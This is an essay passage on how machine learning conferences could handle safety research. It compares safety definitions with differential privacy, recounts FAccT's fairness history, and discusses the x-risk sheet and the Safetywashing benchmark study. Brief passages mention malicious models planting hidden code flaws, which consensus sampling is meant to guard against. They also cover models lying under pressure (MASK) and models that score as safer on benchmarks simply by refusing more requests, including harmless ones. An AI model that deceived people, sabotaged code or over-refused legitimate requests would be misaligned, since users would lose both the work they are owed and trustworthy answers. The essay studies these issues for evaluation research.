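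Rando and colleagues describe how "unlearning", a precise idea from privacy, became imprecise when people applied it to safety. It first meant changing a model so that nobody could distinguish it from one that had never seen a certain record, and exact methods for this exist for simple models. Researchers then tried to make language models unlearn dangerous subjects, such as how to build biological weapons. That knowledge is spread over many documents and overlaps with ordinary biology, so the model they should end up with is no longer clearly defined.

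One answer is that privacy has no complete definition either. Ten years after Dwork and colleagues' paper, the 2016 roadmap found that most privacy objectives still lacked sufficiently precise definitions. Differential privacy covers only what a result reveals because of one person's data. Researchers might likewise find a good definition of one danger from AI long before they can define safety in general. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) takes this approach to the rules that control what an AI agent may access.

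*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers the candidate closest in form to differential privacy. It assumes that a user has several models and does not know which, if any, are malicious. The algorithm picks a model at random, gets an answer from it, and calculates how likely each model was to give that answer. It usually accepts an answer that all the models were about equally likely to give, and usually rejects one that only a single model was likely to give. After a set number of rejections, R, it gives no answer.

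For every set U of unsafe answers, the probability of an answer in U is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models, where the user chooses s. As in differential privacy, the limit holds for every set, so nobody has to list the unsafe answers in advance. Suppose two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing code with a hidden flaw, and the third produces it on purpose. With s = 2 and R = 10, whatever the third model does, the chance of outputting the flawed code is at most 1 in 100,000.

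Consensus sampling's guarantee is only as good as the safest models it uses. If all of those models would give a dangerous answer to the same trick question, the algorithm may give it too. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that harmless models may agree so rarely that the algorithm often gives no answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm that builds up over many conversations. Its baseline is weaker than that of differential privacy, which compares a result with what would have happened without the person's data, when that data could not have leaked. Consensus sampling compares a system with other models, so somebody still has to show that enough of those models are safe.

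*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more ambitious definition. A system would come with a model of the world it acts in, a specification of what it must not do, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The verifier could prove an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification. In principle this could cover loss of control, which a check on single answers cannot. Max Tegmark goes further in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing for systems in which the laws of physics make the harm impossible, since even a superintelligence has to obey them.

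Critics doubt that anyone could prove this about the real world. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because we may be wrong about how the world works. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, one commenter points out that engineers already have well-tested models grounded in physics, and researchers are translating some of these into languages in which a computer can check proofs. This is a good answer for a machine whose dangers are mechanical, but much less convincing for a system that could do harm by persuading people, because nobody has a comparably reliable model of how people react.

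Differential privacy mostly avoids this problem. Its proof depends on the training procedure and the random noise, both of which the researchers control, so they need no theory of what attackers will do. The guarantee is also a property of the training method, so someone who invents a method can prove the guarantee in the paper that introduces it. The definitions in consensus sampling and guaranteed safe AI apply to complete systems in use. Even if everyone accepted one of these definitions, the two students could not prove that their training method satisfied it, because that would depend on which models people trained with the method and how they used those models.

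## Fairness: its own conference and a continuing place in the main ones

Fairness researchers have several definitions of fairness, some of which contradict each other, whereas privacy researchers could bring one precise definition into machine learning from cryptography. Choosing between the fairness definitions is partly a legal and political matter, and in 2018 fairness researchers founded a conference where lawyers and social scientists could take part in that choice. In the eight years since, they have published there while continuing to publish at the main conferences.

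### From a workshop to a conference

In December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran a one-day workshop at NeurIPS on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, known as FAT/ML. By then, companies were using programs to help decide whom to hire, and police were using them to help decide where to patrol. A White House report that year had warned that such programs could discriminate even if nobody intended it. In the workshop's announcement (NeurIPS, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*), the organisers took up the report's call for more technical expertise and asked researchers for meaningful formal definitions of fairness. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, the blogger mathbabe (2014), who took part in the workshop, recalled that nobody else seemed to be thinking about these questions when she left her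 job in 2011 to study them.

The workshop later met at ICML and at KDD, a data mining conference (Dudy, Simson and Long, *Taking Stock at FAccT*, 2026). The separate conference now called ACM FAccT opened in February 2018 at New York University's law school, with Barocas as general chair. ACM FAccT's press release announced 17 papers, chosen by a committee of 46 researchers, and more than 450 attendees. AIES, the AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society, began the same year. By July 2025, FAccT had published 942 papers and AIES 833, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026).

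The main conferences continued to host work on fairness after the subject had its own conference. FAT/ML held its fifth workshop in Stockholm in July 2018, five months after the new conference. Later that year, the organisers of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI* were still asking how different measures of fairness relate to each other.

### Reviewers for law, audits and social science

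The founders of ACM FAccT wanted to bring technical researchers together with scholars of law, public policy and the social sciences, so the conference needed reviewers who could judge a legal argument. In its first call for papers, it divided submissions into six topics, each with its own chairs, so that people who knew the subject would review each paper. One topic covered law, policy and social science, and another covered measurement and audits. An audit tests an existing system from outside, for example by comparing its mistakes on different groups of people. Audits and policy papers don't need a new algorithm, which machine learning reviewers usually look for.

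The conference also adapted to how other disciplines publish. Legal scholars need journal articles, so it let authors present a paper but publish only the abstract, keeping the full text for a law journal. In 2020 the organisers added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and sessions called CRAFT for criticism of the field itself (Shin 2020, *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*). ACM FAccT now uses CRAFT to bring in people from outside universities, including journalists, artists and community organisers.

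This breadth makes reviewing harder. ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports that the conference accepted 325 of 985 submissions. It had 640 reviewers, fewer than the program chairs had hoped for, and the chairs call consistency across disciplines an ongoing challenge. An AI safety conference that reviewed policy proposals, experiments on models and arguments about future systems would face much the same problem.

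### Two fair rules that cannot both hold

Much of the mathematics of fairness developed at the main conferences. One of the best-known papers is *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro presented at NeurIPS in 2016. A program that decides on bank loans satisfies their criterion of *equalised odds* if it approves the same share of people who would repay in every group, and also the same share of people who would not. Another criterion, *predictive parity*, requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to.

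Each criterion seems like a minimum requirement for a fair program. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 50 would repay it, but in group B only 20 would, perhaps because past discrimination left its members poorer. In both groups, the program approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 20 |
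| Applicants who would not | 50 | 80 |
| Approved, and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, and would not | 10 | 16 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The program satisfies equalised odds but not predictive parity. The bank could raise group B's repayment rate to 80% by approving the same 16 applicants who would repay and only 4 who would not. It would then approve 5% of the people in group B who would not repay, compared with 20% in group A, which breaks equalised odds.

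A better choice of numbers would not help. In each group:

odds that an approved applicant repays = odds that any applicant repays × (share of repayers approved ÷ share of non-repayers approved)

For group A this is 1 × 4 = 4, or 80%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 4 = 1, or 50%. Equalised odds makes the last factor the same for both groups, so the results can match only if the groups repay at the same rate to begin with. The only useful exception is a program that never approves anyone who would default.

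In 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a conflict of this kind. The subject was already in the news because of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The program's maker replied that a high score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

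The proofs show that somebody has to choose between the criteria, but the right choice depends on who suffers from each kind of mistake and what the law requires. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, a FAccT paper, criticise programmers for deciding a legal question themselves. US regulators treat it as a warning sign when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group selected most often. (In the loan example, the approval rates are 32% and 50%, a ratio of 64%.) The programmers of popular fairness software turned this rule of thumb into a metric and lost the legal nuances around it. A machine learning reviewer could easily confirm that such software computes the ratio correctly without noticing that those nuances are missing.

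### *Gender Shades* and the companies it tested

At the first FAccT conference, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing photo collections contained mostly light-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They calculated each program's error rate by gender and skin tone.

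In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), which appeared at AIES, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with newer versions of the programs.

| Company | Error on lighter-skinned men | Error on darker-skinned women | Error on darker-skinned women in the repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Microsoft's error rate across all the photographs was only 6.3%, so an ordinary report of average accuracy would have hidden most of the difference.

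Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. For darker-skinned women, Amazon's program was wrong 31.4% of the time and Kairos's 22.5%. These results suggest but do not prove that the publicity pushed the first three companies to improve. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, and the other three may have been working on the problem anyway. In June 2020 IBM left the market for general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon barred the police from using its program for a year. Microsoft said it was not selling face recognition to US police departments and would not until there was a national law. All three announcements came during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the audit was at most one of several reasons.

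*Gender Shades* contained no new algorithm, and its main contributions were a set of photographs and the decision to count errors by group. NeurIPS might still have accepted it, since the conference had published a well-known study of gender stereotypes in language models' word representations in 2016, although that paper also offered a method for removing them. Acceptance was at least more predictable at a specialist venue, whose call for papers explicitly included audits.

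### What an abstract definition leaves out

More accurate face recognition might still be unfair if police use it mainly in certain neighbourhoods. Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues explain this kind of failure in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), from the second FAccT conference. Computer scientists often work by abstraction, which means treating a program as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Selbst and colleagues, whose team included computer scientists, social scientists and a legal scholar, argue that fairness often depends on the parts that researchers ignore. They describe five traps:

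- the framing trap, where researchers study a program's scores but not the judge or loan officer who acts on them
- the portability trap, where they reuse a solution from one setting in another with different rules and customs
- the formalism trap, where they expect a formula to capture a concept that people settle through procedure and argument
- the ripple effect trap, where they overlook how a new program changes the behaviour of the people around it
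- the solutionism trap, where they never ask whether the best answer involves a program at all

In the loan example, both criteria treat the lower repayment rate in group B as fixed. If the bank charges group B higher interest, it may be causing some of the defaults, and comparing approval rates would not reveal that. Still, it is hard to see how a conference could require every author to avoid these traps. A reviewer can check an error rate in a minute, but judging whether a paper has defined its problem too narrowly requires knowledge of the setting where people will use the system.

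Both FAccT and the main machine learning conferences have produced work that other researchers rely on. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, mapped the citations around FAccT's papers and found clusters of related work. The most cited papers were the NeurIPS paper by Hardt and colleagues in the cluster on fairness and machine learning, Selbst and colleagues' paper in the one on social science and ethics, and *Gender Shades* in the one on computer vision. FAccT publishes mathematical work too. Its first conference gave one of its two best-paper awards to a mathematical study of the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, and the other to Chouldechova and colleagues for a case study of a program that helps child protection staff screen calls about mistreatment.

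### Breadth and isolation at FAccT

FAccT became broader than a machine learning conference. Laufer and colleagues classified its 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 and put about 61% under science and engineering, 30% under the humanities, social sciences and arts, and 10% under law, with some papers in more than one category. A third used qualitative methods such as interviews. Papers on law, ethics and social science became more prominent over the four years. Even so, 69% of the papers dealt with fairness and only 26% with accountability. The accountability papers mostly proposed technical audits or industry standards, with little about regulation.

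Many authors also kept the machine learning habit of reusing convenient data. Of the 75 papers that used ready-made datasets, 14 used Adult Income, an extract from the US census, and 13 used the COMPAS records. Only 23 of all 224 papers used original real-world data.

This reuse is one reason so much of the research concerns Americans. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined 128 FAccT papers that had data on people from identifiable countries. In 84% of them, all the people came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States. An earlier study found a Western share of 73% at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. Researchers who collected their own data through interviews or surveys supplied what diversity there was.

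A separate venue is probably not the cause of FAccT's geographic imbalance, since fairness research elsewhere has the same imbalance. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) analysed 692 publications on bias in AI and found that the United States led in every area, while poorer countries were largely absent. FAccT's founders set out to include more disciplines and succeeded, but this did not automatically bring in more countries.

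A specialist venue also doesn't guarantee that papers will identify whom a system harms. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) compares FAccT with AIES and reports that FAccT's papers named specific affected groups fairly consistently, while most papers at the first AIES meeting were much more abstract and named none. The two conferences started in the same year with similar aims, so the difference must come from the choices of their organisers, authors and reviewers.

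Isolation is harder to measure. Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people connected with FAccT, who gave it 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines, but only 3.11 for this mixture's effect on review quality. One respondent feared that FAccT might "isolat[e] people who are concerned with values-oriented work" from other computer scientists. Another had heard people speak of engineers with "true disdain". None of the 54 who described their politics chose conservative or libertarian.

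In a 2025 poll by Dudy and colleagues, most voters agreed that people at FAccT discuss other disciplines' topics respectfully, and the community recognised a tilt towards the US and the West. But only 128 people took part in the poll, about 6.5% of the conference's main online channel, and only 60 answered the survey, about 6.5% of those invited. Both mainly reached people who had stayed in the community, so they probably missed the best witnesses to isolation, such as an engineer who felt unwelcome in 2019 and went back to ICML.

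The 2026 programme gives some indication of who attends now. Of the 325 accepted papers, 115 were mainly about evaluation, 78 about people's experiences with systems, and only 32 (10%) about developing or deploying a system. This balance is reasonable for a community that wants to examine technology critically, but it is a weakness if the aim is to change how developers build systems, because most developers read and publish elsewhere.

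### Fairness in ordinary papers and model reports

The main conferences do not require authors to report results separately for different groups. The two students with the cheaper training method could publish its average accuracy without ever learning whether the errors had moved from one group to another. In a 2019 NeurIPS paper, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that training with differential privacy reduces accuracy most for groups that are rare in the data, a disparity that average accuracy would not reveal. The clipping and noise that protect individuals also remove much of what a model could learn from a small group.

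Fairness has made more progress in the documents that accompany finished models. At the 2019 FAccT conference, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short reports that include a model's performance for different groups. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, adopted the format. But when Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards there, they found that authors completed the section on training much more often than those on evaluation and limitations, where results for different groups would normally go.

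Some general benchmarks now include fairness. HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, scored 30 language models on fairness and bias as well as accuracy. Another test from that year, BBQ, checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. A question might describe a young man and an old man trying to use a phone and ask which one struggled. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell. OpenAI reported BBQ results for its o1 model in 2024, and Anthropic did so for Claude 4 in 2025.

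These companies chose to report the results without any conference requiring it. There seems to be no reliable count of how many model reports include such a test, let alone how many ordinary papers do. A good score is also narrow evidence, because a model can avoid stereotypes in multiple-choice questions and still rank job applicants unfairly. Developers of large models thus commonly test for fairness, but such tests have not become standard in machine learning papers, even though FAccT has published methods for measuring fairness since 2018.

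### FAccT's request to its own authors

Fairness specialists helped persuade other conferences to ask about harm, but for years did not ask about it at their own. Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* that FAccT and AIES did not explicitly require authors to consider adverse impacts. They thought many colleagues assumed their work was harmless because its purpose was good. But a fairness test can make a harmful product look respectable, and a study that pays people to label abusive text may encourage others to expose workers to such text.

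Olteanu and colleagues proposed four separate statements, one each on the researchers' backgrounds, ethical problems during the work, the work's limitations, and possible harm after publication. They acknowledged that so many requirements could overwhelm authors, and that a statement about someone's background could reveal their identity to reviewers.

For 2024, ACM FAccT "strongly encourage[d]" authors to include an adverse-impact statement, and linked to this proposal for guidance. Authors got an extra page if they also covered ethical problems and their own backgrounds. According to Deng and colleagues, the organisers argued that researchers who work on the ethics of computing need to consider their own impact too. In its current author guide, ACM FAccT (2026) still only encourages authors to discuss adverse impacts. The only compulsory statement covers their use of generative AI, and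 the conference can reject a paper without review if its authors don't disclose this. At the 2026 meeting, some reviewers had to spend time enforcing the AI policy instead of engaging with the papers.

FAccT relies more on its reviewers to catch harm. ACM FAccT (2026) tells reviewers who have a concern to read any ethics statement, and to flag the paper if the statement does not satisfy them. The program chairs then study the case and may bring in another expert. Ethics review at NeurIPS is similar, but FAccT's ordinary reviewers are more likely to know the subject.

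FG, a technical conference on recognising faces and gestures, has gone further by making an ethical impact statement compulsory for 2025, according to its *Ethical Impact Statement Guidelines*. Researchers who submit to FG work on the kind of technology that *Gender Shades* tested, so most of them can say which people their systems might misclassify.

### Did the main conferences stop paying attention?

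Silva and Oduro found that 65.8% of ethics papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared at the main conferences, and that the share at the specialist ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. These figures do not support the simple version of the claim, made by critics of separation, that a specialist conference will give everyone else an excuse to ignore its subject.

However, their definition of ethics includes privacy, which has always had a strong place in machine learning and accounts for 949 of the 4,226 ethics papers. Even if all 949 had appeared at main conferences, those conferences would still have published most of the other 3,277 ethics papers (about 1,830, or 56%).

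But the main conferences are also far larger. Ethics made up only 4.2% of their papers in 2025, and most people who attend can easily avoid the subject. They also publish less of some kinds of fairness research than of others. The four machine learning and AI conferences published more than three-quarters of all the papers in the collection, but only 30 of the 254 that focused on race over six years. The specialist conferences published 139 and the language conferences 85. A study of what happened to Black patients or defendants is more likely to appear at FAccT than at NeurIPS, where studies that treat groups A and B as symbols fit easily.

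Separation may have caused this difference, or the researchers who do such studies may have had little success at the main conferences before 2018 and founded FAccT partly for that reason. Silva and Oduro's data begin in 2020, two years after FAccT opened, so they can't show which explanation is right. Extending their count back to 2014 could show whether papers about particular groups became rarer at NeurIPS and ICML once FAccT opened.

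## Proposals to put safety analysis into every paper

Fairness research stayed at the main conferences because many researchers chose to work on it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wants the same for safety on a much larger scale, with over a third of machine learning researchers working on it. He has also co-written a questionnaire for judging how a paper affects catastrophic risk and a study of whether safety benchmarks measure safety. Both are useful for putting a safety analysis in every paper, although he and his colleagues meant them for safety research.

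### A third of the field

Hendrycks gave his target in a comment on a paper he co-wrote for machine learning researchers. The paper lists problems that would make AI systems unsafe if left unsolved. He thinks this work needs thousands of people, far more than the effective altruism community can supply, because it will take many small improvements. A larger field would also make safety methods cheaper, so developers would be more willing to use them.

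He planned to attract these people with interesting problems and prestige rather than compel them. The paper avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and only hinted at existential risk, because he expected both to put academics off. He also told alignment researchers to stop their "textbook territorialism" and welcome capable people who do not post on their forums. Krueger later suspected the same territorialism.

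Silva and Oduro classed 6.4% of the papers at ten conferences in 2025 as being about safety, so reaching the target of a third would take about five times as many. The gap is smaller under Hendrycks's own, wider definition.

Reaching the target would still require nothing of the other two-thirds of researchers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives a better argument for involving them, which is that developers should build in safety early. The designers of the first internet protocols did not, and this still causes problems. The paper cites an estimate for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. That estimate is from a 1984 report on buying aircraft. Aircraft designers know what kind of system they are designing, whereas the inventors of a training method work even earlier and often cannot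 tell what people will build with it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that capabilities researchers concentrate on AI's benefits while safety researchers try to minimise rare but extreme risks. The two groups would have closer contact than they do now and cooperate as security engineers do with other programmers, but Hendrycks and Mazeika do not want every researcher to become a safety researcher.

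### The fifteen questions of the risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, is a form that authors can attach to a safety paper. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, which they define as a risk that could permanently limit humanity's potential. Authors answer seven questions in words and tick a box for the other eight where the description fits. The first eight questions concern the work's long-term effect:

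1. How should the work reduce existential risk?
2. Which dangers does it reduce directly, such as deceptive models or AI weapons?
3. Which indirect causes does it affect, such as the cost of safety features or an organisation's attitude to safety?
4. In what future situation could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life, or at least be very useful?
5. (Tick) Do the results rest on strong theoretical assumptions, lack tests on leading models or depend on delicate settings?
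6. (Tick) Is it implausible that any practical system could do the task much better than people? If so, a future human-level AI may make the work obsolete.
7. (Tick) Does the method depend on hand-made features, expert supervision or people who never make mistakes?
8. (Tick) Does it cost a lot of capability or economic value? Companies would then probably avoid it unless regulators required it.

The rest concern the balance between safety and capabilities:

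9. How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
10. How might it speed up capabilities or bring dangers closer?
11. (Tick) Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already study?
12. (Tick) Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning or planning?
13. (Tick) Are people with high general intelligence or more education known to be better at the skill in question?
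14. (Tick) Does it improve safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities?
15. What else is uncertain or needs explaining?

No single checked box determines whether the work is worthwhile. The third question is included because accidents in complex systems rarely have one cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is simplistic to require every project to directly prevent a particular failure, since cheaper monitoring or a better safety culture can indirectly prevent many failures.

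### The sheet for a well-known paper

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced a popular form of adversarial training. The method trains an image classifier to correctly label images that an attacker has altered, within a fixed limit, to mislead it as much as possible.

In answer to the first question, they compare the attacker with a future AI system that pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want. Such a system would look for any flaw in the stand-in that earned it a high score, so a stand-in that resists attack would be safer. They concede that small changes to pixels may have little to do with this. They tick question 8, because adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images and requires much more computation. In question 9, these drawbacks count in the paper's favour,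 because a method that raises safety while lowering capability clearly improves the balance between the two.

In answering question 10, Hendrycks and Mazeika identify a possible harm, which is that other researchers had used adversarial training to make language models better overall. They still leave questions 11 and 12 blank because they see this as a one-off improvement that is not part of the paper itself. A stricter assessor could have ticked both. But anyone who disagrees with their answers can see exactly which judgement to dispute, which was rarely possible with the broader-impact statements of 2020.

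They supply five completed sheets, each favourable to the paper it assesses. Hendrycks co-wrote two of those papers. In the sheet for a proof that ideal agents tend to seek power, the form's own designers answered "N/A" to question 10, the devil's-advocate question. Without an unfavourable example, it is hard to know what a reviewer should do with an unfavourable sheet.

The sheet would be an awkward fit for the two students with the cheaper training method. They would have to tick question 12, which names efficiency, and probably question 11 as well. That admission would be more informative than anything they would disclose under current conference rules. But the first question assumes that the work is meant to reduce existential risk, and theirs is not. They could say so or invent a connection, and if a conference required the sheet from everyone, many researchers would invent one.

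### Capabilities externalities

Questions 9 to 14 cover capabilities externalities, the gains in general AI ability that safety research produces as a side effect. Suppose a model scores 60 on a safety test and 80 on a test of general knowledge. One method raises the safety score to 70 and leaves the knowledge score at 80, while another raises them to 70 and 88. The second method may have improved safety only by making the model more capable, and a more capable model can also do more damage if misused.

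Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to measure how their work affects both safety and capabilities, and to show that it improves the balance between them. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems can be studied without such models, and that other people will improve capabilities anyway. This is persuasive as advice on what to study next, but it does not help with research in which safety and capability gains are hard to separate, such as training a model to follow instructions.

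Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, judged these side effects one research area at a time. They expect none from research on making models averse to power, because it restricts what a model can do. They prefer research on honesty to research on truthfulness, since a model can become more truthful by knowing more facts. But they warn that honesty research could also have a side effect, because a lie detector might uncover knowledge hidden in a model, which developers could then use to make it more capable.

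The size of an externality also depends on what researchers hold fixed. The students' method reaches the same accuracy with 30% less computation, so comparing accuracy before and after would show no gain in capability. But a developer who used the original amount of computation could do about 1.4 times as much training (1/0.7). A conference rule on externalities would have to require both comparisons to cover the papers that matter most.

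### A defender's doubts about conferences

In a forum discussion of the x-risk sheets, a critic compared them with the safety questionnaires that psychology students complete before running a study. Most students, the critic said, rushed the form before the deadline and ran the study they had already planned. The critic had spent about two years building a forecasting platform, then left because it seemed to do little for alignment. One paper's sheet presented AI forecasting as a way to reduce existential risk, which did not impress the critic, who thought almost any AI paper could claim to help at that level of abstraction. The critic therefore expected frequent use of the sheets to encourage safetywashing, in which people present general capability progress as safety progress.

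Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied that researchers already tell funders their work helps with safety, and can change the story for each audience. A sheet, this person argued, makes them commit to one explanation that others can attack. It also makes researchers who write capabilities papers either admit what they are doing or defend a strained argument in public. But the same person would be a little worried to see sheets at every conference, and preferred to require them only for papers presented as safety work or from researchers who want safety funding. Those people already talk about safety, so the requirement would not push anyone else into doing so.

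This is a conditional standard, like the one for papers that claim robustness. Adopting it means accepting the critic's main point about a universal rule. The defender relied on funders and reviewers to challenge the answers, and they could more realistically do that for a few hundred safety grants than for every paper at NeurIPS.

### Whether a safety score measures safety

A conference could instead require a score on a safety benchmark, which reviewers can check more easily than an essay. The score is useful only if it measures something other than how capable the model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tested this for many popular benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). Their idea of safety includes bias and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) as well as catastrophic risk.

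They worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that make the weighted total differ as much as possible between models. This total is the model's capability score, and it accounts for about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.
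3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

It is 100% if the rankings are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. The capability scores below are real, while the two safety tests are invented. Ranks are in brackets.

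| Model | Capability score | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 (1) | 80 (2) | 55 (5) |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 (2) | 84 (1) | 70 (2) |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 (3) | 62 (3) | 60 (4) |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 (4) | 55 (4) | 90 (1) |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | −7.56 (5) | 40 (5) | 65 (3) |

For test A, only the top two models change places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For test B they add up to 30, and the correlation is −50%. A company could probably raise its score on test A by training a bigger model without doing any safety work, but that would not work on test B.

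Real benchmarks vary just as widely:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (for research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
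| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts that get round safety training | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure TruthfulQA tracks general capability as closely as most capability benchmarks do. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely correlated with general capability. They want anyone who introduces a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, and developers to claim a safety improvement only if safety has improved by more than capability gains would explain.

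A low correlation with capabilities does not make a benchmark good, because a test that assigned random scores would have one too. A strongly negative correlation, like that of the weapons test, means that models become more dangerous as they become more capable. Nobody could use that test for safetywashing, but a conference that set a pass mark on it would mostly reject papers about capable models.

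The correlations also matter less when researchers compare two versions of the same model. If the students trained one version with their method and one without it, at equal accuracy, a difference in TruthfulQA scores would be hard to attribute to general capability. Ren and colleagues accept that this comparison works in principle, but they have seen researchers drop such practices once a benchmark became popular. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported part of the bias test BBQ as a safety result, although the designers of BBQ had included that part only for comparison. A conference rule against scores without a matched baseline could enforce the practice better than custom does.

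### What later studies found

The 2024 results have held up only in part. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that some safety benchmarks, including those on ethics and bias, track capability more closely than they track each other. They also found that two benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often rank models in unrelated or even opposite orders. The scoring method can matter more than the subject, since tests that use a language model as judge tend to agree with one another whatever they are supposed to measure.

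Several companies report accuracy on BBQ as evidence that their models are unbiased, but this score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Either prejudice or poor reasoning may cause a model to miss that a question's text gives no clue to the answer.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that the benchmarks measure three separate abilities. A single safety score would explain only 47% of the differences between models, compared with 77% for three scores. The clearest of the three abilities is strictness. A stricter model tends to score higher on tests of whether it refuses dangerous requests and lower on a test of whether it answers harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A model can therefore look safer on the refusal tests by refusing more requests of every kind.

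Studies disagree on whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, become safer as they become more capable. *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports that more capable models behave more safely in long computer tasks, though it excludes runs in which the model failed to carry out the task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

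The correlations depend partly on which models researchers test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two agent benchmarks on seven models and found a correlation of −64%, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, which is enough to trust a correlation of 80% or more but not to distinguish 30% from 45%. A member of Ren's team acknowledged in an online discussion that their figures might not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques.

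*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that better tests are possible. It separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Reviewers would learn something from such a score that a paper's accuracy figures don't show.

### Papers far from any hazard

The most common objection to requiring a safety section in every paper is that most papers have nothing to put in it. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "N/A" to the checklist question about safeguards because its authors released no models or data. That is a sensible answer, and according to the guidance under the question, many papers need no safeguards. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted about 20,000 papers in 2025, and nearly 19,000 of them were not about safety.

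Supporters can reply that writing "N/A" takes a few seconds, and that authors are poor judges of whether their work is far from any hazard. The students would think theirs is, yet their method could make every language model cheaper to train. This is a good reason to cover general-purpose methods, but not statistics papers. A rule for papers that train or change general-purpose models would cover the students' paper and leave out most of the others.

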